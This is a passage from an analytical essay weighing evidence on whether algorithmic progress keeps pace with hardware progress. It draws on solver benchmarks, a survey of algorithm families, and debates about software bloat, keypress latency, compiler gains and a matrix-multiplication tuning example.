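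Sceptics have a simpler explanation, which is that people quote examples whose algorithmic gains are impressive, and Moore's law is the obvious standard for judging that. On this view, nobody would have sent Hanson figures from a field where algorithms had contributed a tenth as much as hardware.

### Later versions of the claim

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) wrote that much of the evidence outside machine learning indicates "roughly similar importance" for hardware and software across many computing problems. They cite Grace, Koch and colleagues, Fichte and colleagues, and a 2022 study by Adamczewski, which found that hardware had contributed about twice as much as software to progress in computer chess. Most of this evidence again comes from the showcase domains. The exception is Sherry and Thompson's survey. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, it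 shows that algorithm families that improve at all typically keep up with Moore's law, at least on problems of moderate size.

They also wrongly say that Koch and colleagues ran new solvers on old hardware. Koch and colleagues explain that new solvers won't run on machines that old.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image classification every nine months, or 152 percent progress a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval is 4 to 25 months, or 700 to 39 percent a year. They also found that an earlier estimate for image classification could change about tenfold depending on whether the target accuracy was easy or difficult to reach. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more computing power, which makes algorithms look unimportant, but they might never reach a hard one, which makes algorithms look all-important. Time limits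 and the choice of instances distort tests of solvers in much the same way.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is more cautious about the same literature, calling progress "heterogeneous", with some fields stagnating while others improve rapidly.

### The yearly rates side by side

The last column of this table divides the doublings from algorithms by those from hardware, so ratios from 0.5 to 2 are within Hanson's factor of two. A dash means there is no matching hardware figure.

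| Measurement | Period | Algorithms, per year | Hardware, per year | Ratio of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hand-picked SAT instance (bf1355-638) | 1994–2001 | 460% | – | – |
| N-body simulations | 30 years | 115% | 71% | 1.4 |
| One production-planning model | 1988–2003 | 104% | 58% | 1.5 |
| Sparse linear systems | 25 years | 74% | 45% | 1.5 |
| Factoring 232-digit numbers (crude estimate) | 1990–2009 | 68% | – | – |
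| Linear programming, Bixby's average | 1988–2004 | 66% | 59% | 1.1 |
| SAT competitions, repeated instances | 2007–2011 | 24% | – | – |
| Mixed-integer programming, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 22% | 16% | 1.3 |
| SAT competitions, same hardware | 2007–2009 | 15% | – | – |
| Linear programming, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 12% | 16% | 0.7 |
| Median surveyed family, n = 1 billion | to 2019 | 28% | 32% | 0.9 |
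| Median surveyed family, n = 1 million | to 2019 | 15% | 32% | 0.5 |
| Median surveyed family, n = 1 thousand | to 2019 | 6% | 32% | 0.2 |

The rate for the hand-picked SAT instance may include some hardware progress. The 24 percent figure for the SAT competitions may too, because the organisers changed machines in 2011.

Linear programming appears three times, at 104, 66 and 12 percent a year. The highest figure is about seven times the median family's 15 percent at n = 1 million, and the lowest is slightly below that median. Someone can therefore cite linear programming as an example of either spectacular or ordinary progress.

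This range depends on the choice of model and the choice of period. Switching from the production-planning model to Bixby's average, over nearly the same years, lowers the rate from 1.03 doublings a year to 0.73. Switching to the period that Koch and colleagues studied lowers it further, to 0.16. The choice of model accounts for about a third of the total drop, and the change of period for most of the rest, although the two studies also used different instances and different rules for picking the fastest solver.

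Hardware slowed down too. Machines became 59 percent faster each year in Bixby's figures, but only 16 percent faster in those of Koch and colleagues. The ratio of algorithmic to hardware doublings therefore fell only from 1.1 to 0.7, a much smaller change than the drop in yearly algorithmic improvement from 66 to 12 percent. Comparing the recent 12 percent with the survey's long-run hardware average of 32 percent would make algorithms look worse than they were, because hardware improved by only 16 percent a year in that period.

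The figures for linear programming (12 percent) and the median family (15 percent) are also close partly by coincidence. Koch and colleagues timed programs on real instances, whereas Sherry and Thompson counted worst-case steps.

### What "typically" means

At n = 1 million, 30 percent of the surveyed families improved faster than hardware. If "typically" refers to a family picked at random, algorithmic progress is typically slower than hardware progress.

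But just under half of the families barely improved at all. Of the rest, between 55 and 60 percent improved faster than hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu also count only the families that improved. Their claim is correct as stated, but the share depends on problem size. Only about a third of the improving families beat hardware at n = 1 thousand, while about four fifths did at n = 1 billion.

Sceptics generally have the first reading in mind and optimists the second. Each suits a different purpose. The conditional figure is relevant to a company that uses a solver in a field with regular advances, because the company already knows that its problem belongs to the improving half. Someone in 1980 forecasting progress on a textbook problem couldn't have known which half it belonged to, so leaving out the families that later stagnated would have meant choosing the sample by its result.

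Hanson's own claim is weaker than either reading suggests, because he claimed only that the growth rates are within a factor of two of each other. If hardware improves 32 percent a year, half as many doublings means growth of about 15 percent a year, and twice as many means 74 percent. At n = 1 million, the median family improves 15 percent a year, which is almost exactly the lower limit of that range. If the true hardware average was a few points higher, as the survey's other results suggest, the median is just outside the range. The median is well inside the range at n = 1 billion and far outside it at n = 1 thousand.

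I don't think this justifies Hanson's question of why algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates, though, because most families did not improve at close to the hardware rate. Half of the families lie above the median of 15 percent a year, and 14 percent of all families improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, so at most 36 percent can lie between 15 and 74 percent. The others improved much less than hardware or much more, and the median is near Hanson's range because it falls in the sparse middle between these two clusters.

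### When growth rates and running times disagree

The survey's figures alone can't show whether algorithmic progress typically matches hardware progress, because worst-case growth rates are sometimes a bad guide to practical progress. For instance, SAT shows no improvement under the survey's rules, although the winner of the 2022 competition solved nearly twice as many of that year's instances as MiniSat from 2006.

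Integer programming has the same problem. It is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Even so, according to *Operational Research* (2023), researchers in the late 1990s were routinely finding provably optimal solutions to real problems with thousands of variables and hundreds of constraints. Very hard instances still existed, such as the "market split" problems that Cornuéjols and Dawande published in 1999, which were especially hard for the leading method. But people who schedule crews or plan production rarely meet problems like these. Koch and colleagues point out that they also tend to avoid ways of writing a model that current solvers handle badly.

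In linear programming, the growth rate is misleading in the other direction, because it makes Khachiyan's algorithm look better than simplex. Some versions of simplex visit all 2^n corners of certain distorted cubes in n variables. Yet *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) recounts that serious attempts to implement Khachiyan's approach, the ellipsoid method, never performed well enough. Researchers replaced it with dual simplex, which lost the theoretical guarantee but gave "astonishing computational results".

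One of those results is a proof that a plan with 10^10 variables is the best of all plans that satisfy more than 2^100,000 constraints. No computer could list that many constraints. Solvers can instead start with a few, find the best plan that satisfies them, add a constraint that the plan breaks, and repeat until the plan breaks none. Most of the computation uses a method without a good worst-case guarantee.

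Liu's list of lower bounds for the surveyed families includes both linear programming and factoring. Sherry and Thompson's published rules imply very different verdicts on the three showcase domains:

| Domain | Change in the worst case | Result under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Exponential to exponential | No improvement |
| Linear programming | Exponential to polynomial | Transformation |
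| Factoring | Exponential to subexponential | Very large improvement at n = 1 thousand |

The result for factoring is the least certain. Sherry and Thompson group subexponential algorithms with other slow ones, separately from exponential algorithms, so the rule that makes SAT's progress zero doesn't apply. For a number with 1,000 binary digits (about 300 decimal digits), trial division needs about 3 × 10^150 steps and the number field sieve about 7 × 10^25. That improvement averages 38-fold per year over the 79 years from 1940 to 2019. With a million binary digits, however, even the number field sieve would need more than 10^400 steps. No computer could finish with either algorithm, so progress on factoring could be ignored for the same reason as progress on SAT.

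A family rated as stagnant in the survey may therefore have improved a lot for its users, and a high score may come from an algorithm that nobody runs. The sceptics' case is weakest for the families that still take exponential time, because the survey can't distinguish those with much better solvers from those with no progress. Their case is much stronger for sorting and similar problems, where worst-case performance is closer to performance in ordinary use.

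### Could the showcase domains be a random sample?

If three families picked at random had all come from the 30 percent that beat hardware at n = 1 million, it would have been a remarkable coincidence:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent

The same calculation gives 0.6 percent at n = 1 thousand and 8 percent at n = 1 billion. If the draws come only from families that improved at all, the chance at n = 1 million rises to about one in five.

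This is decent evidence that the three examples, which all beat hardware, were not a random sample, but hardly anyone says they were. Grace herself warned about selection, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* introduces Bixby's solver results as the largest measured gains its authors knew of in any related field for those years. The 2.7 percent is the probability that three randomly chosen examples would all beat hardware, not the probability that these three were chosen at random.

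The calculation also doesn't show that people chose the examples because they improved quickly. Airlines and factories would have paid for better linear programming whether or not it was improving quickly. If such demand attracts researchers, and more researchers bring faster progress, then important problems will be well known and their algorithms will improve quickly. The showcase domains would still be unrepresentative of textbook problems, but they might be a good guide to other problems that many people need to solve.

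The calculation also assumes that the three draws are independent, but solver developers borrow techniques from each other. For example, integer-programming solvers now include conflict analysis, which is related to clause learning in SAT solvers. The premise that all three domains belong in the top 30 percent is also doubtful. SAT scores zero under the survey's rules, and linear programming solvers improved more slowly than hardware from 2001 to 2020.

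### Did serial algorithms slow down along with serial hardware?

Hanson favors the explanation that faster hardware drives better algorithms. By 2013, processors were no longer getting much faster at serial work, in which each step depends on the one before, but manufacturers kept adding cores that work in parallel. If Hanson is right, progress in serial algorithms should have slowed while parallel algorithms kept improving at the old rate.

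Serial hardware progress slowed from Bixby's 59 percent a year to the 16 percent that Koch and colleagues measured. When Koch and colleagues kept all eight cores of their modern machine busy, each ran at about half speed, so together they did roughly four times the work of one core running alone. Including this parallel gain brings the total hardware gain to a factor of about 80, or nearly 25 percent a year.

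Linear programming fits the prediction quite well. The standard algorithms improved quickly until 2004 and then hardly at all for about a decade. Simplex is hard to run in parallel, and Koch and colleagues say even the parallel version gains little from extra cores. Barrier methods are better suited to running in parallel and did benefit from it. The most active recent work has been on methods for graphics processors, which are parallel machines.

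Progress in mixed-integer programming also slowed at about the right time. In tests that Koch and colleagues summarise, CPLEX became about 12 times faster between 1997 and 2002, or 64 percent a year, and 4.71 times faster between 2002 and 2012, or 17 percent a year. On the hardest instances, the average speed-up was 528 times in the first period, or about 250 percent a year, and 78.6 times in the second, or about 55 percent a year. The second test probably understates progress, because the old solver ran out of time on 732 of the 2,928 models and the new one on only 87.

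Both slowdowns have other plausible explanations. In 1998 Bixby's team added about thirty years of neglected theory to CPLEX in one release, which could only be done once. According to the slides Bixby presented for Gurobi in 2017, practitioners considered linear programming a solved problem, and its speed was holding back only about 2 percent of mixed-integer models. Developers may have worked on other things because few customers needed faster linear programming. Simplex also became about three times faster on large models after 2015, although serial hardware was still improving only slowly.

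SAT is a clearer counterexample. Most progress there came from single-core solvers, and the counts by Biere and colleagues show no general slowdown after 2006.

The dates of the improvements in the survey fit Hanson's explanation less well. Improvements to serial algorithms peaked in the 1970s, about three decades before serial hardware slowed. Progress in parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s, long before ordinary computers had several cores. Much of this work was theoretical, and researchers needed proofs more than fast machines. Hanson's explanation plausibly works better for solvers, whose developers test each change on thousands of instances, than for worst-case growth rates.

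He also predicted that algorithmic gains will slow again once limits on power use slow the growth of parallel hardware. Nobody can test that yet, because parallel hardware is still improving quickly.

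## Does software bloat cancel the gains?

Few people run a SAT solver, but almost everyone waits for browsers, phone apps and word processors. If these programs slow down as fast as hardware speeds up, most people won't notice any software progress, however good the best algorithms become. This view is usually stated as the law that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up. Wirth credited it to Reiser in 1995, but programmers now often call it Wirth's law.

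### Wirth's evidence

Wirth's evidence was about the size of software. Around 1970, he recalled, an operating system had to run in 8,000 bytes of memory and a compiler in 32 kilobytes, while their successors in 1995 needed megabytes. He thought modern software would be unusable if hardware hadn't become a thousand times faster. But he didn't time an old program against a new one, and he admitted that such laws are "neither provable nor refutable".

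Wirth's own figures don't show software growing faster than hardware. He wrote that text editors had become 100 times larger in about 25 years, or 20 percent a year, and that Intel's processors had become 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, or 47 percent a year. Size is also a poor guide to speed. Code that never runs takes up storage but hardly any processor time, and a search that tries every possibility can be slow even if it takes only a few lines of code.

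Wirth did show that software could be much smaller. Between 1986 and 1989, he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote Oberon, a system for workstations with its own file system, network, compiler and editors. Its core, including the compiler and an editor, took up less than 200 kilobytes. But they kept it small partly by leaving out features. The basic system worked only with text and had no pictures or icons, which Wirth considered "cute but not essential". He blamed bloat partly on customers who couldn't tell essential features from pleasant ones, but many of those customers would presumably have disagreed with him about which features were essential.

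### Where the hardware gains went

It is hard to tell how much of the extra computing power was wasted, because nobody systematically measures how a program's use of resources changes over the years. Larus makes this complaint in *Spending Moore's Dividend* and then collects what evidence he can. One of his examples is the Windows print spooler, which queues documents for a printer. Processors had become 50 times faster, but the spooler had not, even though its design in 2008 was still similar to that of Windows 95.

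Oliver Foehr, a developer at Microsoft, estimated in an email that new functions, mainly for security and notifications, had slowed the spooler by a factor of 1.5 to 4, and that more elaborate printer drivers had slowed it by another factor of 2. The image of a page had also grown from 1 megabyte to 96, because printers had gone from 300 dots per inch in black and white to 600 in colour. If all of the work grew in proportion to the image, a page would need between 1.5 × 2 × 96 = 288 and 4 × 2 × 96 = 768 times as much computation as before. Much of the work probably didn't grow that much, but the spooler could clearly have used up a 50-fold gain without any waste. Foehr's figures are an expert's informal estimates rather than measurements.

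Larus also ran small experiments with a program that displays "Hello World", in which using a pop-up window added far more computation than using a newer language. In C++, displaying the text in a window took 20.7 times as much computation as printing it in a plain text console. In the newer language C#, it took 30.6 times as much. Switching from C++ to C# multiplied the computation by only 1.5 in the console and 2.2 in the window.

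Other overhead is harder to justify. Larus cites a study in which a sample IBM business application made 268 method calls and created 70 objects to convert one date to another format. By contrast, he reports that checking for certain memory errors slowed the Singularity operating system by only about 4.5 percent, which seems reasonable for the added safety.

Microsoft's recommended hardware requirements for Windows grew at about the same rate as Moore's law, except for disk space, which grew faster. Larus plausibly explains why software's demands tend to grow with the hardware. Developers usually leave tuning until a program is nearly finished, and stop once it runs acceptably on an ordinary computer, even if more tuning could halve the resources it uses. If so, response times should stay near the limit of what people tolerate. This supports a weaker law than Reiser's, in which software uses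 up the gains from hardware but doesn't exceed them.

### From keypress to screen

The best-known measurements of everyday slowness come from Luu (2017), a software engineer who felt that computers had been quicker in his childhood. He filmed computers with a high-speed camera and measured the time from when a key started to move until the screen had finished showing the character. He used each system's default terminal, a window for typing text commands, and rounded the results to the nearest 10 milliseconds. They include:

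| Computer | Year | Clock speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 1 MHz | 30 ms |
| Gaming PC, 165 Hz display | 2014 | 3.5 GHz | 50 ms |
| Commodore PET 4016 | 1977 | 1 MHz | 60 ms |
| iMac G4, Mac OS 9 | 2002 | 0.8 GHz | 70 ms |
| PowerSpec G405, Linux, 60 Hz display | 2017 | 4.2 GHz | 90 ms |
| Lenovo X1 Carbon, Linux | 2016 | 2.6 GHz | 110 ms |
| iMac G4, Mac OS X | 2002 | 0.8 GHz | 120 ms |
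| Lenovo X1 Carbon, Windows | 2016 | 2.6 GHz | 150 ms |
| PowerSpec G405, Windows | 2017 | 4.2 GHz | 200 ms |
| Symbolics 3620 | 1986 | 5 MHz | 300 ms |

For this one task, Reiser's law looks literally true. The PowerSpec with Windows took nearly seven times as long as the Apple IIe, even though its clock is more than 4,000 times as fast. But Luu measured whatever machines he came across over a few months, and the one with the longest delay dates from 1986. Across his full list, the median delay is 60 milliseconds for the five machines from before 1990 and 100 milliseconds for the twelve setups from 2014 to 2017. Several of those twelve are the same machine with a different display or operating system.

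Keyboards and displays also cause some of the delay. The Apple IIe's keyboard circuits took less than 8.6 milliseconds to register a key, while Luu puts typical modern keyboards at 18 to 30. PC Gamer's *The latency problem* quotes his finding that the median keyboard now adds as much delay as an entire fast 1970s machine. With Linux, the PowerSpec took 170 milliseconds on a display that refreshed 30 times a second, but 90 after Luu added a cheap video card that allowed 60 refreshes a second.

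Luu tested the gaming PC with different displays and found that its delay was about 36 milliseconds plus the time the display took to show 2.5 frames. A keypress arrives on average halfway through a frame, so half a frame of waiting is unavoidable. The other two frames come from buffering, where the system queues images before showing them. At 60 frames a second, two frames take 33 milliseconds, slightly longer than the Apple IIe's entire delay.

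Comparisons on the same machine are better evidence about software. Mac OS X responded 50 milliseconds later than the older Mac OS 9 on the same iMac, and Windows responded 40 milliseconds later than Linux on the same Lenovo. Part of the difference may still come from the default terminals, which Luu thinks can easily account for 20 to 30 milliseconds.

Better algorithms would do little to reduce these delays. Andy Matuschak, who used to work on the iPhone's interface software, told Luu that responding to a touch usually takes only a few milliseconds of computation. Most of the delay arises because the touch passes through several separate programs and may have to wait at each one. An Apple IIe runs one simple program that writes straight to the display memory, so it has no such queues. Any of the modern machines would still be much faster on a long calculation.

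Phones have not become steadily slower to respond. Luu measured the delay before a web page started scrolling, which was 70 milliseconds on an iPhone 4s from 2011 and 80 on an iPhone X from 2017, a difference that could be mostly rounding. On Android, the delay was 240 milliseconds for an HTC Rezound from 2011 and 110 for a Google Pixel 2 XL from 2017. Some terminal developers also reduced their programs' delays after Luu published measurements of them. Earlier public tests had compared how much text a terminal could process per second, so developers had worked on that instead.

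### How much do compilers help?

Compilers translate programs into machine instructions and can make those instructions more efficient. If compilers improved quickly, they could offset some bloat without extra work from programmers. In 1998 Todd Proebsting suggested that they improve very slowly. He guessed that a compiler's optimisations make a typical program four times as fast, and that researchers had worked on them for about 36 years. That is two doublings in 36 years, or about 4 percent a year. He concluded that researchers might do better to work on programmer productivity.

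*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) tested the guess by running standard test programs on a 600 MHz workstation. Optimised programs ran on average 3.3 times as fast as unoptimised ones for whole-number work, and 8.1 times as fast for scientific calculations with decimals. Spread over the 45 years since compiler research began in 1955, that is a doubling every 26 years for whole-number work and every 15 years for scientific calculations.

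Neither Proebsting nor Scott compared old compilers with new ones. Scott compared compilers from a single era with their optimisations on and off, then assumed that the whole difference in speed had built up gradually since 1955. If compilers from 1970 already provided half of it, progress since then was slower than his figures suggest. His test could also understate progress, because even with optimisation switched off, the compiler for whole-number programs still did some. For the scientific programs, he took the optimised times from the manufacturer but measured the unoptimised ones with a different compiler, so the factor of 8.1 partly reflects the difference between the two compilers.

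A reply in Computational Complexity's *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) is that some of these optimisations later become part of the hardware, which then gets the credit. William Pugh, whom Scott cites, argued that optimisation is also valuable because it makes convenient programming languages fast enough to use. On that view, some of the benefit was easier work for programmers, which running times don't measure.

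The law is therefore a rough guess with modest support. But even Scott's higher rate for compilers, about 5 percent a year, is far below the 60 percent he gives for hardware, so compilers could have offset only a small part of any bloat that grew as fast as processor speed.

### One calculation, nine programs

The most striking example of recoverable waste is a matrix product written as three lines of Python loops. Leiserson and colleagues (2020) reported a total speed-up of about 60,000 times, and Berger (2023) gives the same factor. An MIT version in Chen's slides (2025, *Software Performance Engineering*) has slightly different timings and a total speed-up of 53,292 times.

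The task is to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. Each of the 4,096² entries in the result combines a row of one matrix with a column of the other, which takes 4,096 multiplications. That makes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications and as many additions. Chen's times are for a cloud server with 18 processor cores:

| Version | Time | Speed-up from this step | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
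| Python | 21,042 s | – | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 s | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 s | 2.1 | 18 |
| Different loop order | 178 s | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler optimisation | 54.6 s | 3.3 | 385 |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 s | 18.0 | 6,921 |
| Divide and conquer | 1.30 s | 2.3 | 16,197 |
| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 s | 1.9 | 30,272 |
| Vector instructions by hand, and other tuning | 0.39 s | 1.8 | 53,292 |

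Python takes almost six hours because its interpreter decodes each statement every time the statement runs, here 69 billion times. Java translates the most heavily used code into machine instructions while the program runs, and a C compiler translates the whole program before it runs.

The next gain comes from swapping two of the three loops. Processors fetch data from memory in blocks, each holding eight numbers on this machine. The original program moves down a column of the second matrix, where neighbouring numbers lie far apart in memory, so it uses one number from a block and then has to fetch another block. With the loops swapped, it moves along rows and uses all eight.

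Switching on the compiler's optimisations makes the program 3.3 times as fast, which happens to equal Scott's average for whole-number programs. Splitting the rows among the 18 cores then makes it almost exactly 18 times as fast again, though few programs divide up so neatly.

Even then, the program loses time fetching data. A single row fills the first-level cache, a core's smallest and fastest store of recent data, so numbers drop out before the program needs them again. The divide-and-conquer version repeatedly splits the matrices into quarters until the pieces fit. This cuts fetches that miss the first-level cache from 8.6 billion to 64 million. Finally, vector instructions carry out the same operation on several numbers at once. The compiler can insert them automatically, but choosing them by hand and rearranging the data to suit them speeds up the program by a further factor of 1.8.

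None of these steps is algorithmic progress as Sherry and Thompson's survey defines it. Divide and conquer turns one matrix product into eight products of matrices half as wide, and 8 × (n/2)³ = n³, so the number of multiplications stays the same. Strassen's method needs only seven products. By contrast, the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm, which nobody uses, counts as a speed-up of about 180 at this size under the survey's formula.

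### Who actually loses a factor of 53,000?

Very few people would write the slow version for serious work. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) says that Python is "completely unsuited for" the task and that the results will probably be very exaggerated. Python programmers normally use a library of ready-made code that specialists have tuned. In Chen's test, Intel's library took 0.41 seconds, which was almost as fast as the best hand-tuned version. An informal test in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* found much the same for smaller matrices. Simple Python loops took 130 to 140 seconds to multiply two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, while the NumPy library took about 40 milliseconds.

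The matrix multiplication example doesn't seem typical. Chen himself describes it as "an exception" with unusually large gains. Speed-critical code also often sits in a library, and a program can spend most of its time there even if the rest of it is slow Python.

But some slow programs can't be sped up by calling a library. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* also describes a company's recommendation program that took about a second to run. Rewriting it in C, with the same exponential-time method, cut the time to below 10 milliseconds, making it more than 100 times as fast. This is one programmer's recollection, but the case is probably more typical than the matrix product.

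Bloat also explains at most part of the factor of 53,000. Of its 15.7 doublings, 4.2 come from switching from Python to C, 4.2 from using 18 cores instead of one, and 7.3 from fitting the code to the machine. Wirth wanted programmers to simplify, but the fastest version here is much longer and more complicated than the Python loops, and it depends on a particular type of processor. Tuning code can therefore conflict with removing bloat. Similarly, Luu noticed that the devices whose delays were again as short as those of the quickest old machines, such as the iPad Pro, achieved this through more complicated engineering.

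### What people get in exchange

Much of the slowness comes from choosing other benefits over speed. According to the National Academies, companies accepted slower languages such as Java and Python because they valued correctness and functionality more than speed. When Leiserson asked MIT students what mattered more than performance, their first answers were deadlines and cost. Chen's slides add security, portability and ease of maintenance, and describe performance as a currency that programmers use to buy such things.

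The trade-off isn't always worthwhile. Even *Some software bloat is OK* (2025) lists over-engineering that serves little purpose, such as splitting a tiny application into many separate services, or adding interfaces "just in case" and using them once. It also attributes bloat to tight deadlines and to developers of large programs often not understanding the whole system. Wirth made much the same complaints thirty years earlier. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the slowness comes from useful features and how much from carelessness, so claims that most of it is waste, or that most of it is worthwhile, rest on examples.

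Sometimes programmers can keep the convenience and recover the speed. Gordon (2023), in *Python-based compiler achieves orders-of-magnitude speedups*, describes a tool from MIT and elsewhere that compiles Python code to machine instructions. If such tools work widely, the old trade-off between convenience and speed would seem to be due partly to a shortage of good compilers.

### Is waste evidence of slow progress?

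Of the three meanings of software progress, the bloat argument applies mainly to the speed of everyday programs. It also applies to implementation, because bloat is one way code can be poorly suited to its machine, but it doesn't apply to the best known algorithms.

Bloat can't cancel the measured gains in SAT and linear programming solvers either. Koch and colleagues and Biere and colleagues timed complete programs, so their results already include any slowdown from bloat in newer versions.

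A sceptic can object that faster algorithms don't help users unless they make it into the programs people use. If a new word processor takes as long to open as the old one did on a much slower machine, users don't benefit from the fact that somebody could have written a faster one. This is a fair objection to optimists who generalise from solvers to all software. But comparing waiting times leaves out what newer software adds, such as colour printing, security checks and the ability to run many programs at once. A fair test would run old and new programs on the same machine and the same task, as the solver studies do. Luu's comparison of two operating systems on one iMac comes closest, but it covers only a single keypress.

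Recoverable waste can count as slow progress in the past or as room for fast progress in the future. The matrix example compares programs on one machine at one time, so on its own it can't show a rate. Software got worse only if the gap between typical code and well-tuned code widened, which it probably did for many programs. Chen recalls that many early programs wouldn't fit on their machines without intense tuning, which left less room for waste. Some of the waste in today's everyday software is therefore evidence that programmers used hardware less and less efficiently.

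Removing this waste would also speed programs up, but the same waste can be removed only once. Recovering a factor of 10 over twenty years would make programs 12 percent faster each year, the same rate Koch and colleagues measured for linear programming. Chen's fastest matrix program already reaches 42 percent of the server's theoretical peak, so with the same number of operations it could become at most 2.4 times faster on that machine. Leiserson and colleagues expect such gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", unlike the regular gains that Moore's law used to bring.

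Programmers have more reason to look for inefficiencies now that single cores improve slowly. Larus predicted that vendors would tune sequential code and remove old features to make space for new ones. Luu was less hopeful about delays. He saw individual developers improving particular programs, but nothing that would make the default experience much better for most users.
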